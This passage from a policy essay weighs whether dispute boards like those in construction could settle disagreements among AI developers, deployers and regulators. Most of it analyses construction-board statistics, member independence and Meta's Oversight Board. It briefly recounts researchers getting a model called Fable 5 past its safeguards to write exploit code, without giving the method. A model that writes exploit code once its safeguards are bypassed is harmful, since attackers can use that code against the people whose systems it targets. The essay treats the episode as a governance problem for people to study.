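The severity scale fills a different gap by rating how serious a problem is, but a rating alone does not settle whether the model should stay online. The parties would also have to attach consequences to the levels. For example, they might agree that a developer must switch off the affected capability within two days of a CJS-3 finding, and that the deployer pays nothing while it is off. A board could then work as boards do in construction, deciding whether a finding was really CJS-3 and leaving the consequences to the agreement.

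The parties would also have to agree on which of their documents the board should apply. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes developing exploits. Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to write exploit code in one case. A board applying Anthropic's list to the June events might well have found that the safeguard had failed, while a board applying the severity scale might have rated the same event CJS-0. Both findings could be correct, since a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything new, but they would point towards different decisions about the model.

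These gaps may not be permanent. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should not only set rules for AI but also build the institutions that produce and apply them, such as registers of frontier models. A registration scheme could supply much of what a board would need. If each developer had to register a particular version of its framework before release, along with the severity levels at which it would act, the parties to a later dispute would be arguing about the same text. This is an inference from Hadfield's argument, which is about legal infrastructure in general, not dispute boards.

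No agreement between a developer and a deployer would solve the hospital's problem. The two companies can divide losses between themselves because each can charge for the risk it accepts, but the hospital receives nothing for bearing its share. A board agreement could at least leave outsiders free to sue and require the board to publish its decisions, but the companies could not consent to the risk on outsiders' behalf. Only a legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, might be able to do that.

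### Questions a panel could answer

Most of these objections are much weaker against a panel that only establishes facts. Such a panel might be asked whether GPT-5.5 can write the same exploit as Fable 5, or how often a new classifier blocks ordinary debugging. A regulator that put these questions to experts would keep all of its authority. It could ignore their answers, although it might then have to explain why to a court.

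Deciding how many false alarms ordinary users should put up with to make hacking harder is a matter of policy. The central test in the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is also a matter of policy. Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster and how many people it might hurt, but they have no special authority to say how many better medicines would make that chance worth taking.

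Some questions that look factual, such as which baseline to use, are partly policy choices. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could argue that anything GPT-5.5 will do for a customer is publicly available. But the bill's exemption for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Officials could reply that, by the same logic, rival models should not count, although the severity scale seems to count them.

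More testing would not settle the disagreement over whether to compare a model with its rivals or with a world without them. Somebody with public authority has to choose that baseline, and a panel could then make the comparison and report its findings. If the panel chose the baseline itself, it could decide much of the case before looking at any evidence, and the regulator might not notice until the panel reported.

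## How well boards have worked in construction

According to Reed Smith's *To DAAB or not to DAAB part one* (2019), the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation reports that 85% to 98% of boards' recommendations and decisions are not followed by arbitration or court proceedings. Supporters of dispute boards usually quote this figure. The law firm's example is the Katse Dam in Lesotho, where the parties brought 12 disputes to the board and took only one of them to arbitration. The arbitrators agreed with the board.

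The figure may well be accurate, but it counts any dispute that goes no further as a success, whether the loser obeys the board the next day or ignores it and the winner, short of cash, settles for half. Studies of what the parties did after hearing from the board give lower numbers.

### Obeyed, arbitrated or neither

The most useful data on binding decisions comes from a survey that Geoff Smith and Leo Grutters presented in 2018. They gathered figures on 231 projects with boards, including projects from outside the Foundation's membership, partly to give the development banks evidence. FIDIC contracts were used on 96% of the projects, and most of the boards issued decisions rather than recommendations. By Glover's account, the survey covered 512 findings. The parties complied with 66% of them immediately. They took 32 (6%) to arbitration, and arbitrators overturned seven of those.

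Glover notes that arbitrators overturned only seven of the boards' 512 decisions, or 1.4%, and calls the results "powerful evidence" that boards work. But the 1.4% treats the 480 unchallenged decisions as correct, and nobody checked them. Arbitrators overturned 22% of the 32 decisions that went to arbitration, and a larger share of those they actually decided if some of the 32 cases had settled or were still pending. That share isn't the boards' error rate either, because a losing party is more likely to challenge a decision it thinks it can overturn. The true rate is probably between 1.4% and the share overturned in arbitration.

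The decisions behind the 66% figure were mostly ones that the contract obliged the parties to follow at once, and in about 174 cases they did not. At most 32 of those cases went to arbitration. In the other 142 or more, the loser may have paid late or negotiated a discount, or the winner may have given up. The published figures do not separate these outcomes.

The losing party may simply give up because arbitration is expensive. In their *International Arbitration Survey* (2019), Pinsent Masons and Queen Mary University of London asked people with recent experience of international construction disputes how large a claim had to be before arbitration made commercial sense. The most common answer among companies' in-house lawyers, at 43%, was between $11 million and $25 million. In the King's College survey, individual respondents most often put the value of the claims that boards heard at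 between $2 million and $5 million. Many board decisions may therefore go unchallenged because the amount is too small to justify arbitration. The parties still benefit if the board was right, but the lack of a challenge does not show that the loser found the board convincing.

### California's 1,182 issues

California's transport department, which kept unusually detailed records, made three-person boards compulsory in 2000 for projects worth more than $10 million. Glover reports that the boards made non-binding recommendations on 1,182 issues, favouring the contractor in 48% of them and the state in 37%, and splitting the remaining 15%. Contractors choose most of the claims that reach a board, so their higher success rate does not show that the boards were biased towards them.

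The state accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. Each side accepted about two thirds of the split recommendations.

Assuming each side accepted every recommendation in its favor, the state accepted about 323 of the 567 recommendations against it, and contractors accepted about 192 of the 437 against them. Both sides probably accepted between 80 and 120 of the 177 split recommendations, depending on how often they accepted the same ones. Altogether, both sides accepted between 50% and 54% of the recommendations outright.

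This is much lower than 85%, but the two figures are compatible. A party that rejects a recommendation can still use it to bargain, and a contractor that has lost before three neutral engineers may drop the claim. Arbitration filings against the department rose from 36 in 1996 to 57 in 1998, before boards became compulsory, and averaged 17 a year between 2013 and 2017. One filing can cover several issues, so these numbers do not give an exact rate, but they suggest that most disputes with rejected recommendations were later settled or dropped.

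Boards probably caused some of the fall in filings. But the department introduced single-person advisers for smaller projects in 2007, and the number of filings also depends on how much the state is building and how well it writes its contracts.

The state's higher acceptance rate fits the argument that a board's opinion helps officials justify a payment they might otherwise have to defend alone. It also fits the simpler explanation that the state had the weaker case more often when it lost. The published percentages are not enough to distinguish between the two.

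### Whether projects finish sooner

If boards keep disputes from delaying work, projects with boards should run late less often. Florida's transport department tested this in a 2002 audit that compared its projects with boards to 60 projects without them. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages.

| | With a board | Without a board |
|---|---|---|
| Average time overrun | 11.5 days (1.84%) | 105.3 days (19.1%) |
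| Average cost overrun | $1,675,369 (12.12%) | $1,448,997 (17.89%) |
| Implied planned length | About 625 days | About 550 days |
| Implied original price | About $13.8 million | About $8.1 million |

The difference in delay between projects with boards and those without is very large. Projects with boards went over budget by a smaller percentage but by more dollars, because they were roughly 70% bigger, if the estimates are right.

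The difference in size also makes the comparison hard to trust. Florida did not assign boards to projects at random. Larger jobs may attract more experienced contractors, and the state may have put its better managers on them. Settling disputes faster also seems unlikely to remove nine tenths of all delay, because much of it comes from weather, bad ground and late design changes. If the auditors measured delay against a completion date that the parties had already extended, a board that recommended extra time would have made a late project appear to be on time.

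Florida's arbitrations also fell, from 11 in 1998 to two in total from 2006 to 2009. Glover counts this as further evidence for boards. But *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024), the National Academies' review of how American states handle these claims, reports that Florida's State Arbitration Board had decided only one of the department's cases since 2007 and that it was "common knowledge" that the arbitration process was not working. Arbitrations may therefore have fallen because contractors saw no point in filing.

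Australian research from 2014, reported in the Foundation's own newsletter, compared projects that had boards with an industry norm. It concluded that an ordinary project was 2.3 times as likely to finish late as one with a board, and 6.5 times as likely to finish more than three months late. The comparison has the same weakness as Florida's, because an owner careful enough to appoint a board at the start is probably careful about other things too.

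Researchers could run a fairer test in California, which, according to the National Academies, now requires a single adviser on contracts with bids between $3 million and $10 million and a full board above that. They could compare contracts just below $3 million with those just above it, since the two groups should be closely similar apart from the adviser. Florida can no longer repeat its own comparison because it now requires boards on every project.

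### What the King's College survey adds

The survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira is the largest study of boards so far, but many of its answers come from very few people. It covers 4,019 boards reported by 213 respondents: 156 individuals who work with boards, 34 companies, 18 institutions that appoint or administer them, and five funders. Respondents answered anonymously and could skip questions. Two people who sat on the same board could both report it, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not remove the duplicates.

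In the King's College survey, 55% of individuals and 50% of companies said a board typically cost no more than 0.5% of the project's value. This is broadly consistent with the 2018 survey, which put a board's direct cost at 0.05% to 0.5% of the final contract price. Individuals most often reported a total cost of $100,000 to $200,000, and companies $200,000 to $300,000. These figures exclude the parties' own spending. About a third of companies said the parties brought in outside lawyers always or most of the time.

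On a $100 million project, a board that cost 0.5% of the project's value would cost the two sides $500,000 in total. The Pinsent Masons and Queen Mary researchers used $3 million as their threshold for a high-cost arbitration. At those prices, a board would pay for itself if it prevented one such arbitration in every six projects. That seems achievable on a difficult tunnel, but on a simple road the parties may pay for years of unnecessary meetings.

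Boards are not especially quick. Respondents most often said the process took between 76 and 90 days, about what you would expect from FIDIC's 84-day limit.

Among individuals, 86% found boards very or extremely useful for preventing disputes, compared with 46% of companies. Individuals most often said that a board's early efforts had avoided the dispute completely, while companies most often said that these efforts had "relatively reduced" it. Neither group could really know, since disputes that never happened can't be counted. A board member who calms an angry meeting may reasonably believe he prevented a lawsuit, while the company's manager may think the two sides would have calmed down anyway.

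The survey's most surprising conclusion is that parties obey binding decisions about as often as they follow recommendations. Its authors write that compliance with the two is "not significantly different". The answers were as follows:

| How often parties complied | Always | Most of the time | Sometimes or rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, 117 individuals | 26% | 40% | 20% | 13% |
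| Decisions, 120 individuals | 32% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| Recommendations, 23 companies | 30% | 13% | 52% | 4% |
| Decisions, 23 companies | 17% | 35% | 39% | 9% |

The individuals' answers support the conclusion fairly well, but the companies' answers are harder to reconcile with it. Companies most often said that parties followed recommendations only "sometimes" but obeyed decisions "most of the time". Someone arguing for binding boards could rely heavily on that difference.

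With answers from only 23 companies, the survey can neither establish that binding decisions work better than recommendations nor rule it out. Twelve companies said that parties followed decisions always or most of the time, and ten said the same of recommendations. However, seven companies said that parties "always" followed recommendations, while four said so of decisions.

Comparing boards that recommend with boards that decide would be doubtful even with a thousand companies, because the two kinds work in different settings. Boards that recommend are mostly American, while boards that decide mostly work under FIDIC contracts in other countries, often on projects that development banks finance. A Florida contractor who accepts a recommendation and a ministry that refuses to obey a decision differ in much more than the wording of their contracts. Testing whether binding force makes a difference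 would require comparing similar projects under the same legal system.

Among companies, 72% said that at most one board decision in ten went on to arbitration or court, as did 67% of individuals. Half of the companies said that when a case did go further, the later ruling was never substantially different from the board's.

The evidence on enforcement is thin. Glover reports that those who sought to enforce a board's decision succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time, but only three of the ten people who answered that question gave that answer. Another three said that enforcement had succeeded no more than 20% of the time.

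The two companies that answered reported lower success rates, one of between 51% and 60% and the other of 10% or less.

### Who answers the surveys

Much of the evidence comes from people who believe in boards or earn money from them. Kathleen Harmon's surveys were for years the main academic source. Her first covered 63 people who had attended the Foundation's annual meeting in 2001. Of the 48 whose answers she could use, 89% agreed that a board would minimize the cost of disputes. Harmon warned that a different group might have answered differently.

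She then sent out 703 more questionnaires in 2002 and got 456 back, a very good response. 88% agreed that boards contribute to a project's success, and 79% said that a board made the work more likely to finish within budget. But 86% said that they had never lowered a bid because the contract included a board. One contractor gave the sensible explanation that he based his mark-up on past costs, so any savings would reach his prices only slowly.

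Only 12.5% of the people contacted for the Foundation's own survey in 2010 replied, and 72% of those who replied were members. Even so, only 51% thought the quality of boards' recommendations was very good. The King's College researchers had independent academic posts, but they tested their questions on a steering committee that included Glover. Sceptics therefore had little part in choosing the questions or answering them, though this doesn't mean that anyone distorted the results.

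In 2023 the National Academies collected replies from state transport officials and from 38 lawyers, consultants and neutrals who worked on construction disputes. Of the officials who had received a board's recommendation, 67% said that parties frequently complied, compared with 42% of the practitioners with experience of recommendations. About a quarter of the practitioners who had used standing boards found them typically ineffective, although many in the group served on boards themselves. Those who did not usually serve on boards preferred mediation by a wide margin. The groups were small, and the review warns against relying on the percentages.

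One practitioner, who helped develop the boards and served on them for decades, thought their success rate had "steadily declined" and blamed this on lawyers and on agencies that had come to see every recommendation as a win or a loss. An official at an agency that had never used boards doubted that "the juice is worth the squeeze" and asked for measurable data. The review recommends that states get an objective assessment of their programmes, which is reasonable after half a century of using boards.

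The survey by Pinsent Masons and Queen Mary University of London, by contrast, probably understates how often parties comply with boards' decisions. Its 646 questionnaires came from people who had been involved in international construction disputes, many of which had reached arbitration. Only 28% said that parties frequently complied with decisions made before arbitration, while 41% said that parties did not comply voluntarily. The question covered adjudicators and other procedures as well as boards, and only 22% of respondents had recent experience of dispute boards. People who work on arbitrations also see the decisions that failed and seldom hear about those that both sides accepted. In interviews, some of them said that parties were more likely to comply with a standing board's decisions, especially if the board was appointed at the outset.

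The same respondents were less sure than Glover that arbitrators agree with earlier decisions. When asked how often an arbitration reached the same conclusion, 40% said frequently, 36% said half the time and 25% said infrequently. These answers are hard to reconcile with the textbook claim that tribunals had upheld boards on every project where a dispute went beyond the board, though again the question covered more than boards.

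### Why parties strike the clause out

All of these figures exclude parties that never had a board, and FIDIC's users delete or amend the board clause more often than any other. A party that expects disputes, or expects to gain from delay, has good reason to remove it. Parties that keep the clause are probably more cooperative to begin with, so boards would look successful even if they had no effect.

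Compulsory boards reduce this problem, since a contractor that wants the work has to accept one. California's boards were compulsory on large projects, and the parties accepted only about half of their recommendations. That rate may be closer to what boards achieve with parties who did not choose them. But compulsory programmes are far from universal. The National Academies found that 15 state transport departments used boards in some form, and that only Texas appeared to have specific statutory authority for binding boards.

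In the King's College survey, 26% of companies had discussed including a board and decided against it. Of the seven companies that gave reasons, six mentioned cost, three said they did not know how boards worked, and three said the findings were too hard to enforce. A board usually costs less than 1% of the budget, but the parties have to pay for it from the start, while any saving comes later and is hard to prove. Some companies may also cite cost because they don't want to admit that they would like to keep the other side's money for longer.

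Trust seems to matter more in some countries. In a 2020 study in Indonesia, Sarwono Hardjomuljadi asked 45 employers and 80 contractors why they were reluctant to use boards. Contractors' main reason was expense, while employers' was the lack of trusted and respected people to appoint, followed by doubts about impartiality and possible trouble with national auditors. The concern about auditors suggests that a board may not protect officials everywhere. An auditor in Jakarta may see an opinion from three engineers as an excuse for overpaying, even if one in California might accept it. In Vietnam, 2022 research found that parties used boards in fewer than 8% of disputes and that nearly two thirds of respondents had never used one.

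### Reading the figures for AI

Applying any of this to AI is an inference, and the most popular figure, the share of disputes that went no further, is the least useful. The dispute over Fable 5 ended without a lawsuit, so it would count as one that went no further, even though there was no board and the model was offline for more than two weeks. A regulator that rejects a board's advice doesn't need to start an arbitration, because it can leave its order in place. An AI board could therefore report that 98% of its recommendations went no further while officials ignored most of them. Recording how long the board took and whether each side did what it recommended would be more informative.

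In the 2018 survey, parties did not promptly comply with about a third of the decisions, which is a reason for concern about binding decisions on safeguards. Most of these decisions were about construction claims, where interest could at least partly compensate for late payment. But if a developer took an extra month to fix a serious jailbreak, attackers could exploit it for that month.

Selection bias would probably be worse in AI than in construction, at least while joining a board was voluntary. Anthropic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would have been good candidates for a board, but they solved their problem without one. The Department of Defense would have been much harder to recruit because it wanted no supplier to limit its lawful uses of Claude. A voluntary board might therefore build an excellent record on disputes that the parties would have settled anyway.

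A party that lost before an AI board would also find it easier to explain why it rejected the recommendation. American officials and practitioners both said that parties to construction disputes usually reject a recommendation because they think it conflicts with the contract or the facts. If an AI developer and a regulator had never agreed on a text, the losing side could nearly always claim that the board had applied the wrong standard.

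California's transport department was free to reject its boards' recommendations, but it still accepted 57% of those that went against it. This is some reason to think that officials will take unwelcome advice from experts they helped to choose. But a bad recommendation could do far more harm in AI than in road building, so AI regulators would probably accept a smaller share.

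## Who appoints, pays and removes the members

California's officials and contractors had helped to choose the board members whose recommendations they accepted or rejected. Most construction contracts rely on the same joint choice and add rules about money, jobs and private conversations to keep members neutral once they start work. These rules can remove the most obvious reasons for favouring one side and expose others early, but they cannot make members fair-minded.

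### How construction contracts protect a board

Each party must usually approve the other's nominee, and the two nominees recommend a chair for both parties to accept. An employer that picked all three members could fill the board with friends. With an agreed chair, a nominee who always sides with the party that chose them still has to persuade another member. The right to reject nominees can delay appointments. Under the American Arbitration Association's model terms, a party can reject a nominee without giving a reason, according to Aceris Law's *Dispute Boards and International Construction Arbitration* (2020).

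Each member signs an agreement with both parties that sets the rules on personal ties. FIDIC's (2017) version excludes anyone who has worked for the employer, the contractor or their personnel in the previous ten years, including as a consultant. Members may have no financial interest in either party, or in the project beyond their board fees. They must also disclose past and present relationships with the parties' directors, officers and employees, and report anything new that might cast doubt on their independence. Disclosure can reveal ties that the rules don't ban, and it lets the other party object before the member has decided anything.

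A member may not discuss a future job with either party while serving, unless both parties and the other members agree. Otherwise, an employer could hint to a member that a well-paid consultancy would follow once the tunnel was finished. Members also may not give one side private advice about the contract, and the parties may not ask for it, because a member who had told the contractor how to word a claim would later have to judge that claim.

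The parties normally split the cost equally, so that no member depends on one side for the whole fee. Members of FIDIC boards receive a fixed monthly sum for following the project and a daily rate for visits, hearings and decisions, whoever wins. If the parties cannot agree on the rate, an outside official sets it within 28 days, which stops a reluctant party from using the fee to delay the board. According to Aceris Law, if one party refuses to pay its half, the other normally pays everything and claims the money back later. This keeps the board working, but its members depend on one side for the whole fee for a time.

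Members' pay is fairly modest. In the King's College survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, individual respondents most often put a member's daily fee at $2,001 to $3,000, and about half put the annual retainer below $25,000. One described a board on which an ordinary member earned more than both the chair and the other member, which seems likely to cause suspicion.

Under FIDIC's contracts, the two parties can end a member's appointment jointly, but neither can do so alone. Otherwise the loser of the first dispute could dismiss the board before the second, and the members would know it. The parties also agree not to hold members liable for their work, except in serious cases such as fraud or gross negligence. Without this protection, a member who feared a lawsuit from a rich employer might find it safer to rule for the employer.

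A party that has good reason to distrust a member therefore needs another way to remove them. Under FIDIC (2022), the party has 21 days from learning the facts to bring a challenge, which the International Chamber of Commerce decides. The deadline stops a party from holding back an objection until it sees whether it has won.

### Where the protection is weak

The rules deal better with a member's past employment than with repeat appointments by the same companies. FIDIC requires members to disclose earlier board work involving the same parties but does not appear to disqualify them for it. A member who earns a living from boards has a reason to please the companies that appoint them most often. One respondent to the King's College survey suspected bias because parties kept proposing the same member. Another said that qualified newcomers struggle to get a first appointment, which keeps the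 pool small.

Public records of challenges to named dispute board members are hard to find, probably because the proceedings are confidential. In the closest well-documented case, *Cofely v Bingham* (2016), the High Court in London found grounds to remove Anthony Bingham as arbitrator in a British construction dispute between the energy company Cofely and Knowles, a firm of claims consultants. Over three years, cases involving Knowles as a party or adviser had supplied 18% of his appointments and 25% of his income as an arbitrator and adjudicator. The judge found that these figures, and Bingham's hostile response when Cofely asked about them, created a real possibility of bias, but did not find that he was actually biased. A dispute board member could easily get similar shares of appointments and income from one large employer.

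The right to reject a nominee may also offer less protection than it appears to. One company told Nazzini and Macedo Moreira that contractors often accept the employer's candidate "for commercial reasons", even though that person often has a connection with the employer. A contractor may not want to begin a job with a disagreement if it hopes to win the next one. An individual respondent wrote that employers often prefer a local member who has retired from a long career in their own organisation. The same respondent had watched a fellow member question a party's representatives in the member's native language when they struggled with English, and said everyone suspected the member was giving them advice.

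Familiarity is harder to deal with because it comes from the same site visits that make a standing board useful. After four years of meetings, a member may understand the tunnel very well and also like the people building it. Replacing members halfway through would limit such attachments, but the new members would have to learn the project from scratch.

Informal opinions create a similar problem, because a member who has already stated a view may be reluctant to abandon it at the formal hearing. In construction, arbitrators can partly remedy this by considering the question afresh, and FIDIC bars board members from serving as arbitrators. An AI board whose technical findings nobody would later review would lack this remedy, so it should probably give informal opinions more sparingly.

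### How often users suspect bias

The King's College survey asked how often respondents had suspected a board member of bias. The people who work with boards and the companies that use them gave very different answers:

| How often they suspected bias | Individuals: chair or sole member | Individuals: other members | Companies: chair or sole member | Companies: other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
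| Up to 10% of the time | 83% | 74% | 48% | 48% |
| 11% to 30% | 13% | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| More than 30% | 5% | 8% | 36% | 24% |

Only 25 companies answered, so the 36% represents nine of them. That is still a bad figure for a procedure that depends on trust. The individual respondents include people who sit on boards and are unlikely to suspect themselves, while the companies include some that lost and may have blamed the board. The survey measures suspicion of bias, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the bias itself.

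Individuals suspected ordinary members more often than chairs, as you would expect if some nominees favour the party that chose them. More companies reported frequent suspicion of chairs than of ordinary members, but only by three. In both groups, the most common reason was a member's relationship with a party or its representatives, cited by 60% of individuals and 70% of companies. Disclosure is supposed to deal with such relationships, so either members are disclosing too little or the parties are appointing people whose ties they already know about.

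Formal challenges to members are extremely rare. The seven institutions that decide them reported four in six years, one against a chair or sole member and three against other members, and upheld none. Most suspicions may be groundless, but many parties will also keep quiet because, if their challenge fails, they must bring their next dispute to the member they accused.

Doubts about impartiality also keep some parties from using boards at all. In Hardjomuljadi's *Use of Dispute Avoidance and Adjudication Boards* (2020), Indonesian contractors, like employers, doubted that candidates were impartial. They ranked this third among their reasons for reluctance, just behind a shortage of trusted people. In a 2017 survey, the main complaints were cost, unfamiliarity and the lack of a supporting law. Trust may have become a bigger worry once Indonesia passed such a law, but the 2020 questionnaire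 also offered more reasons to choose from, so the two lists are not strictly comparable.

Hardjomuljadi proposes a modified board in which the national auditor can give advice that influences the decision. That could reassure an official who is afraid to approve a payment. A private contractor in a dispute with a state-owned company might like the arrangement less, because the auditor is also part of the state.

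### Finding members for an AI board

FIDIC's ten-year rule would exclude a large share of the people who know most about frontier models. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the rule would bar everyone who has ever worked there from a board dealing with Anthropic. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the rule would bar all but the first people to leave it from a board dealing with OpenAI. An article in Fortune (2026) says that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

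A former OpenAI employee could sit on an Anthropic board under the same rule, since OpenAI would not be a party. But a finding that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate could make a lot of money for anyone who still held OpenAI shares, so an AI board would need to treat shares in competitors as a conflict of interest too. It could not sensibly exclude everyone with a pension, because almost every broad stock-market fund holds Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company. American ethics rules for federal officials already exempt diversified funds, and a board could copy that exemption.

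The shortage of qualified people who haven't worked for an AI developer depends on the question. Many such people could judge whether Fable 5's exploit code gave an attacker anything new, because that is largely a matter of computer security. Judging whether a new classifier will resist the next jailbreak is harder without experience of building such systems. A board might have two members from security firms, universities or other regulated industries, and one former developer employee who had sold their shares. Three years away from the company might be enough for that member, given how quickly the technology changes, but any such number is a guess.

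Existing evaluators are an obvious source of members, but their independence varies. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. FIDIC's ban on accepting anything "of value" from a party would arguably cover the credits. Model access is more like letting an engineer onto a building site, since evaluators can't do the work without it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. This is no reason to doubt her work, but a board would have to decide whether disclosing such a tie was enough. An evaluator embedded full-time with a developer should probably give evidence to a board and leave the decision to others.

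The case of Epoch AI, a research group, shows why the timing of disclosure matters. Epoch published its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until December, when OpenAI announced a striking score on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. Epoch later said it should have been more open. The score may have been sound, but outsiders learned of the connection after they had begun relying on the result, which was bound to make the connection look worse.

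*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack important features that are standard in older industries. A dispute board with full access and strict conflict-of-interest rules would still rely partly on AI auditing, a young field, for its evidence.

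Two companies could split the board's fees, but a regulator would need public money for its half and could leave the board short of funds by not requesting it. Alternatively, an independent body could collect a levy from all large developers and spend it on the board. Congress funded a new overseer of auditors similarly after the Enron scandal, through compulsory fees paid mainly by listed companies. With a levy, no single developer would be paying the members who rule on its disputes, although the industry as a whole would still pay them.

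### Parties with more than one role

Joint selection works in construction because the parties have opposing interests. Every extra dollar for the contractor comes from the employer, so a candidate both accept is probably not under the influence of either. This reasoning does not always hold in AI.

When Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon was selling access to the model. It was also a major investor in Anthropic, having committed $8 billion by late 2024, and had its own Nova models competing with Claude. It has since helped draft the severity scale that might be used to rate the next jailbreak. As a seller and investor, Amazon would lose money from a long suspension, but as a competitor it might gain. An outsider could not tell which of these interests would guide its choice of a board member.

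If Amazon and Anthropic set up a board together, they could easily agree on three able people who were reluctant to take profitable models offline. These members would be neutral between the two companies, but a hospital hurt by a jailbreak would have little reason to trust them. To guard against this, someone with no stake in either company would have to choose at least the chair.

If a regulator is added and the developer, the deployer and the regulator each name one member, the two companies' nominees could outvote the regulator's whenever the companies agree. It would be fairer to give the companies one nominee between them, the regulator another, and both sides a say over the chair. Arbitration rules often take this approach when several parties share a side, and let an institution appoint the whole tribunal if those parties cannot agree. But the sides may change, since Amazon might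 support Anthropic against the government in one dispute and support the government in the next. A standing pool of perhaps nine members, with three chosen for each dispute, would suit changing sides better than three fixed seats.

The government also has several roles. It restricted Fable 5 as a regulator while fighting Anthropic in court as a former customer. Its most qualified nominee might come from CAISI, which tested the safeguards. But CAISI belongs to the same department as Lutnick, who publicly defended the government's handling of the episode. A rule against nominating current employees of any party would exclude CAISI's staff as well as Anthropic's, though the government could still call CAISI's staff as witnesses.

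Filling the board with public officials would help with the legal objection to private people making public decisions, but it would make removal a bigger worry. President Trump dismissed members of several supposedly independent federal commissions in 2025. If a president could dismiss board members in the same way, they would lack the most important protection that a construction contract provides, which is that neither party can end an appointment alone.

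### Who controls the evidence

A member also needs to see the evidence, and in a security dispute the government may control who can. If officials believed that a foreign intelligence service had used a jailbreak, they might be able to share their reasons only with people who hold a security clearance. The government decides who gets and keeps a clearance, and American courts have been reluctant to second-guess those decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The government could therefore in practice veto the developer's nominee by refusing a clearance, or remove a sitting member by withdrawing one, even if the agreement protected that member from removal.

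The time it takes to get a security clearance is a good reason to appoint members early. The Department of Defense took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret clearance. Vetting one person can be quicker, but nobody could rely on finishing it within the week that a dispute over a suspended model might allow. The court that approves American foreign-intelligence surveillance partly solves this problem by keeping a list of outside lawyers and experts who are eligible for clearance. It can ask them to raise arguments that the government might not. An AI board could keep a similar list and use it in a fixed order to replace any member who lost clearance during a case, so that the government could not choose the replacement.

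The developer also controls the evidence, and Anthropic usually withholds the internal design of its models even from METR. If a developer refused to show the board evidence it needed, the members could assume, as courts sometimes do, that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case. That assumption would be harder to apply to a government with a real security reason for withholding evidence, but the board could at least state publicly that it had not seen the evidence.

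### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest technology precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the members, so Meta cannot withhold a fee after a ruling it dislikes. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. These rules strongly protect sitting members, but Meta still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

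Appointment was more one-sided, because Facebook chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. Users whose posts the company had removed did not choose any members. The equivalent on a construction board would be letting the employer choose the first chair and help choose everyone else.

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law. Its broader recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. The Board overturned four of the five Facebook decisions it reviewed in its first batch of rulings, in January 2021, so the members were evidently willing to disagree with the company that had chosen them.

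A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the two powers. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta appears to have carried out the binding rulings fairly consistently. By the Board's own count in late 2025, Meta had also implemented about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations, although this seems to include partial changes. This is higher than the 57% of unfavourable recommendations that California's transport department accepted, but some of Meta's changes were small and cheap. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas withdrawing a frontier model for a week could cost a developer a great deal. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that an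 AI company would obey a binding order to withdraw a model.

Members of the Oversight Board have begun recommending outside oversight to AI companies, an idea in which they have some stake. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* examines the trust that appoints a majority of Anthropic's directors. The article calls the trust innovative but objects that the agreement behind it is secret, that its trustees serve terms of only one year, and that shareholders can override the trust in ways few outsiders understand. A trustee who needs reappointment every year is in a weaker position than a construction board member who stays until the project ends. Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, also argues for outside oversight of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*.

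An article in Just Security proposes oversight that is independent of both companies and governments and "answerable only to the public interest". Several bodies, including oversight boards, academic laboratories and councils of users, would work together as a counterweight to both. A dispute board, by contrast, is independent because it answers to two opposing parties at once. That is enough when only those parties are affected. A deployed model also affects other people, so its board might need at least one member whom neither the companies nor the government chose.

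Even a well-protected board can rule only on the cases referred to it. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the Oversight Board, which later criticised Meta for acting hastily. An AI developer could similarly obey its board's rulings on every jailbreak but rewrite the safety framework the board was supposed to apply without consulting it.

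## What happens when a decision is wrong

A neutral board can still get a case wrong. In the 2018 survey, arbitrators overturned very few board findings, but a single wrong decision can involve a lot of money. After the expansion of the Panama Canal, arbitrators ordered a contractor to return about $250 million that a board had awarded it.

### The Panama Canal locks

In 2009 the Panama Canal Authority, the public body that runs the canal, hired a consortium called Grupo Unidos por el Canal (GUPC) to design and build a third set of locks for larger ships. The consortium's members were Sacyr of Spain, Impregilo of Italy (now Webuild), Jan De Nul of Belgium and Constructora Urbana of Panama. Wolters Kluwer's *Sacyr v. Panama and the Limits of Recasting Contract Claims* puts the price at about $3.35 billion. The price was a lump sum, so GUPC had to absorb any extra cost unless the contract entitled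 it to more money.

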